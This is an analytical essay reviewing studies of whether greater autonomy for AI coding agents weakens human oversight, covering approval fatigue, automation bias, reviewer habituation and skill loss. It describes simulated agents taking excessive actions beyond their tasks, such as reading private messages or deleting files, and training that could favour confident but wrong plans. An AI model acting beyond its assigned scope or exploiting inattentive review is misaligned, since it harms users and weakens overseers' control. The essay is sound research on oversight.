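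This is evidence that agents gained the means to do more, but not that people supervised them less, because Stein notes that autonomy depends on how people configure the agent. The study also estimates usage from downloads and does not observe whether agents called the tools. Its data covers only the last two months of 2024.

### The gap between capability and use

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites the smooth growth of the longest turns across model releases. It also found that from August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions per session fell by 39%.

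The staff figures are weaker evidence of unused ability than they appear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, so people may have stepped in less because the model had improved. Interventions per session would also fall if sessions became shorter.

Time horizons are an uncertain way to measure the gap between what agents can do and what they do in deployment. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is based on how long the tasks take people. If Claude worked seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn would cover about five hours of human work, and the two figures would match. The same problem affects Baumann and colleagues' comparison of their 55-minute turns with a 12-hour METR estimate.

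The conditions also differ, because METR's agents work with no user to interrupt them or answer questions, and their mistakes have no real consequences. At the 50% horizon, agents fail half the time, so someone who needs the work to be right has good reason to hand over shorter tasks or check on the agent earlier. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did this, so part of the overhang may be abilities that are too unreliable to use.

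A proper comparison would require estimates of how long people would take to do the tasks they give to agents and a record of how often the agents finish those tasks without help, but turn lengths provide neither.

### When the default changes

Anthropic has since given Claude Code more freedom by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in "auto mode" from 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator has set a different default. Instead of asking the user to approve each action, Claude Code uses an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

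Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Those who still saw permission prompts approved 97% of them, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

The change raised permitted autonomy in a single step for people who had kept the old default. It also means that later research can't directly compare sessions from before and after the change, because a session without manual approvals used to reflect a user's choice and may now reflect only the default.

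## Whether greater autonomy weakens human oversight

Many users of Claude Code no longer approve its actions one by one, and on several plans the default settings no longer prompt them to. This could mean that human oversight is weakening, but that phrase covers three different claims: that people check fewer of an agent's actions, that they miss more of the errors in the actions they do check, and that greater autonomy causes either change.

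A simple formula separates the number of checks from their quality:

share of errors caught = share of errors that reach a person × share of those that the person recognises

If 80% of an agent's errors reach a user who recognises half of them, the user catches 40% of all the errors. Turning off approvals lowers the share of errors that reach the user, unless they review the work later, and inattention lowers the share they recognise.

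| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| People check fewer actions | Records of what people reviewed, before or after the agent acted | A count of users who turned approvals off |
| People check less well | The share of known errors that people catch | A rising approval rate, since the agent may have improved |
| Greater autonomy is the cause | A comparison in which only autonomy differs | Autonomy and oversight changing over the same period |

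*Waypoint* (2026), which presents a tool for planning work with coding agents, cites an earlier system whose agent could not write code until an engineer approved its plan. Engineers approved 82% of the plans. That rate is consistent with most of the plans being good, but also with the engineers barely reading them.

### How oversight could weaken

The worry that automation weakens human oversight is older than AI agents. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to step in, leaving them least prepared when they are needed most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new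 experiment.

They describe several mechanisms, the simplest of which is volume. An agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. If an agent takes 300 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to understand each one, the person can follow 60% of them. If the agent becomes twice as fast, that falls to 30%, even if the person is just as careful.

Repeated requests for approval can also make users less attentive. If one request in 200 is harmful, a user will typically see many harmless ones first and may learn to click "yes" without reading. Even users who read the requests can find them hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example,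 a command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. These reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

Even attentive people may accept a system's output when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A related bias, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own view. Both reduce the share of errors that people notice, however many actions they check.

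Someone who has not followed the agent's work may also not know what it has done or why. They have to piece this together before they can intervene, perhaps while the agent is still working. Over months or years, people who rarely do a task themselves may lose the skill to judge whether it was done well.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, then training will favour confident, easily skimmed plans over correct ones. They don't measure this effect.

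The mechanisms work on different timescales. Volume matters immediately, fatigue builds up over many requests, and skills fade slowly. A two-hour experiment can test whether people understand what an agent has just done, but not whether years of relying on agents make them worse programmers.

### How developers supervise coding agents

The most detailed account of supervision that Mitchell and colleagues cite is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). It draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 16 used agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

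The developers supervised agents by setting limits and writing standing instructions in advance, planning the work with them, watching them run, and reviewing the results. They rarely watched the agents run, and most never looked closely at the agents' reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers split their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly.

When reviewing results, developers relied on shortcuts:

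| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat code that passes its tests as correct | The tests miss the error |
| Skim the code and the agent's summary | The error is subtle, or the summary is wrong |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer does not know enough to notice the error |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but they were poorly equipped to recognise a mistake.

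Other developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on, and another sometimes reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a person's. They relaxed mainly for prototypes and demonstrations, where errors mattered less. The interviews show that experienced developers use risky shortcuts, but not how many errors they miss or whether they were more careful before they had agents.

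Public code reviews provide better evidence of change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by AI agents, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenths, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

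Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approval rates for agents' code better than justified trust does. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The size of the agents' changes stayed about the same. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose number of comments fell most.

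That last point is weaker than it looks, because reviewers use comments largely to point out problems. If the agents' code improved, reviewers who read it just as carefully would approve more of it and comment less. Developers updated the agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. They concede that they cannot rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified. Their results show that reviewers became more willing to approve agents' code, but not that they missed more errors.

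### Experiments on checking an agent's actions

To measure how well people check an agent's actions, researchers need to know in advance which ones are wrong. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used a simulated agent for this purpose. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised it through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

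Participants used one of three permission systems. The first asked them about every action. In the second, an AI model let 8 harmless actions through and asked about the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. In the third, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asks about everything | Model screens first | User sets rules |
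|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions that the user was asked about | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Share of those that the user approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions blocked, by user or rule | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Even people who had to approve every action let through 40% of the excessive ones, meaning those the task didn't require. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and they may well have wanted it. Excluding that call, people who had to approve every action still let through 32% of the excessive ones, and some of them let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

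The people who received the most requests also blocked the most, whereas a simple theory of approval fatigue would have them checking worst. But 18 requests take only a couple of minutes, so the experiment could not show what happens after hundreds.

Users who set their own rules blocked a smaller share of excessive actions than users who were asked about every action. The difference was about 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32 points. Overly permissive rules explain little of this, because the users who set rules were asked about 133 of their 148 unblocked excessive actions and approved them. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group that set its own rules.

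### Experiments on understanding

People who delegate coding to an AI agent may understand the code less well and so be worse at finding its errors. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with a simpler tool, a chatbot that writes code on request but cannot act by itself. Each of their 35 participants wrote one short program alone and another with the chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in the participant's two programs and a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them.

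| Code | Errors found | Typical time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 33 seconds |
| Written with the chat tool | 80.0% | 42 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87 seconds |

The difference between working alone and with the tool was statistically significant but modest (p = 0.043). The tool also cut the average time for writing a program from about 25 minutes to under 15, while checking the result took only half a minute longer. These times are estimates that adjust for differences between participants and tasks. For programs this small, a developer could spend some of the saved time on a more careful review and still finish sooner, but participants did not test the code from the chat tool noticeably more than their own.

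Code from an agent may be closer to the "never seen before" row, because the user may not have read it as the agent wrote it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an actual agent by randomly assigning 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students then answered questions about their own code.

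Agent users built more accurate games but understood them much less. The gap in understanding was more than 0.8 standard deviations (p < 0.002), so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average chatbot user outscored nearly four in five agent users. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing autonomy directly, because both groups had AI help and differed in how much work they could hand over. The researchers had heavily restricted the chatbot, so the gap between an agent and an ordinary chatbot would probably be smaller.

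The study also tested the students' understanding of code rather than their ability to oversee an agent. They did not have to find errors or stop harmful actions. Agent users did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how changing a piece of code would change the game, which are arguably the closest to what a reviewer has to work out.

Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically scored 62% on the questions, while those who accepted edits file by file scored 78%. The groups had only six and seven people, and the second group had also done better on an earlier web programming test, so better programmers may simply review more carefully.

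### Experiments on skill

The best-known experiment on skill also tested a simpler tool. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with the assistant scored 17% lower on a later test without AI, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), and did not finish significantly faster. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that in trials with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations.

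AI doesn't always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI did better on a later test taken without it. One study session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added about a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students who had used AI were also more likely to break the rules of the first test, so part of the gain may not reflect learning.

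How people use the tool may explain the difference. In several experiments in the review, people who asked the AI for explanations or hints did better afterwards than those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use the AI, so motivation or ability could also explain the pattern. If the way they used it did cause the difference, that is a concern for agents, because people use agents mainly to have work done for them.

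All of these experiments tested people who were learning something new. Bainbridge was concerned with people losing existing skills through disuse, and there is less evidence on that. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study that reported a risk of lost skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies after they had worked with AI. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, which was a specialised medical tool. None of the experiments described here tested whether programmers lose existing skills after long use of agents.

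### Replies to the argument

In Anthropic's data, experienced users approve fewer actions but interrupt more often, which suggests that they are replacing step-by-step approval with monitoring and intervention. People can even catch more errors by checking fewer actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and makes 20 errors, 12 of them among the 100 riskiest actions. Someone who must approve each action and recognises 30% of the errors catches 6, while someone who examines only the riskiest 100 and recognises 80% of the errors there catches about 10.

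This requires a good way to identify risky actions and people who pay more attention when they have fewer to check. Yan's results cast doubt on the second requirement. When a model removed harmless requests and left a short list of mostly excessive actions, people still approved 46% of those. The interviews also offer little evidence that developers now monitor agents closely. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers put their effort into planning and final review, although longer tasks might give them more reason to watch.

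Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also gave routine checks to reviewing agents but kept some decisions for themselves, partly because "agents and humans catch different types of errors". If a person catches 50% of errors and an agent independently catches 60%, together they catch 80%. If the person becomes less careful because of the agent and catches only 30%, human oversight is weaker, but together they still catch 72%, more than the 50% the person would catch alone. The benefit shrinks if the agent and the person tend to miss the same errors.

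Another reply is that a company can require many approvals at first and fewer as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable, but proving reliability takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that an agent fails on less than 1% of tasks, a company needs about 300 tasks in a row without a failure, and that record applies only to similar tasks and the same model. The record also depends on reviewers catching errors, so careless review can make an agent look ready for fewer approvals. If an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 actions and reviewers notice only 8, its measured error rate will be 0.8% instead of 2%.

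People may also adapt. Mitchell and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that agents differ from earlier tools such as search engines, because users have to authorise actions instead of just judging results. They also cite people's own reports of fading attention and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI, but neither measures how well people supervise agents.

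An experiment that Oertel and colleagues cite gives the objection some support. People who used an outside aid on a task later remembered less of it, but the loss almost disappeared when they knew a memory test was coming. Neither Oertel and colleagues nor Balepur and colleagues told their participants beforehand about the later tests, so developers who know they will have to maintain the code may pay more attention than these participants did.

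Companies choose how much autonomy to permit, so they can keep requiring approvals however good their agents become. Oversight therefore doesn't have to weaken, but it may still do so, because waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the total time as agents get faster. An hour's wait for a reviewer matters little if the agent needs a day for the work, but makes up most of the total time if the agent needs five minutes.

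### Whether autonomy is the cause

The experiments give fairly good evidence that people who hand over more of the writing understand the resulting code less well, at least in the short term. They do not show that the growth in agents' abilities has weakened oversight in everyday use. That would require a chain of effects in which better agents lead people to grant more freedom, and more freedom leads people to check less or less well. Other things can change each of these at the same time:

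| Other cause | How it could produce the same pattern |
|---|---|
| Experience | Users learn which actions are safe and stop checking those |
| Choice of task | People give agents more freedom on prototypes, which they would check less anyway |
| Product defaults | A company turns off approvals for everyone at once |
| Commercial pressure | Deadlines lead people both to delegate more and to review less |
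| Better agents | People find fewer errors because there are fewer to find |

Weak oversight can also lead to greater autonomy, since someone who dislikes reviewing has a reason to turn approvals off. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle agents' requests for permission. How closely people checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. A study that doesn't account for these factors could easily attribute their effects to autonomy. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat them as a lasting preference.

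No study tracks autonomy and oversight together from 2020 to 2024, so the claim that greater autonomy weakens oversight is untested for those years. The main studies described here of how people supervise agents collected their data in 2025 or later. The experiments also did not compare weaker and stronger agents, so it is unknown whether, or by how much, oversight changes when an agent's time horizon doubles.

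A suitable experiment would vary capability and permission separately. Researchers would randomly assign developers to an older or a newer model, without telling them which, and to a setting in which the agent either asks permission for every action or continues until the user interrupts. Everyone would do the same tasks under the same deadlines. The researchers would plant equally difficult errors in every agent's work, much as airport security inserts fake threats into X-ray images. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies plant errors to test their reviewers.

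The researchers would record how many actions each person examined and how many planted errors they caught. Comparing the two settings with the same model would show the effect of permission, and comparing the two models in the same setting would show the effect of capability. If each person were given work with ten planted errors and people differed moderately in skill, about 216 participants would be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%. Testing whether extra freedom lowers the catch rate more with a stronger model would take about four times as many. Repeating the test over several months, with some tasks done without AI, would show whether fatigue or loss of skill increased the effect.

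The experiment should also count the agents' own errors, because weaker oversight doesn't always let more errors through. If an older agent makes 100 errors and people catch 60%, 40 remain. If a newer agent makes 50 and people catch only 40%, 30 remain. Whether the newer agent's work is better depends on how serious the remaining errors are.

A company could run a larger version of this experiment by changing the default permission setting for randomly chosen users without changing the model. That would isolate the effect of permission in real work, although planting errors in customers' projects would need their consent. Researchers could reconstruct part of the earlier period using models from different years with downloadable weights, which developers cannot withdraw as OpenAI withdrew the first GPT-4. The participants would still have years of experience with AI that users in 2020 lacked.
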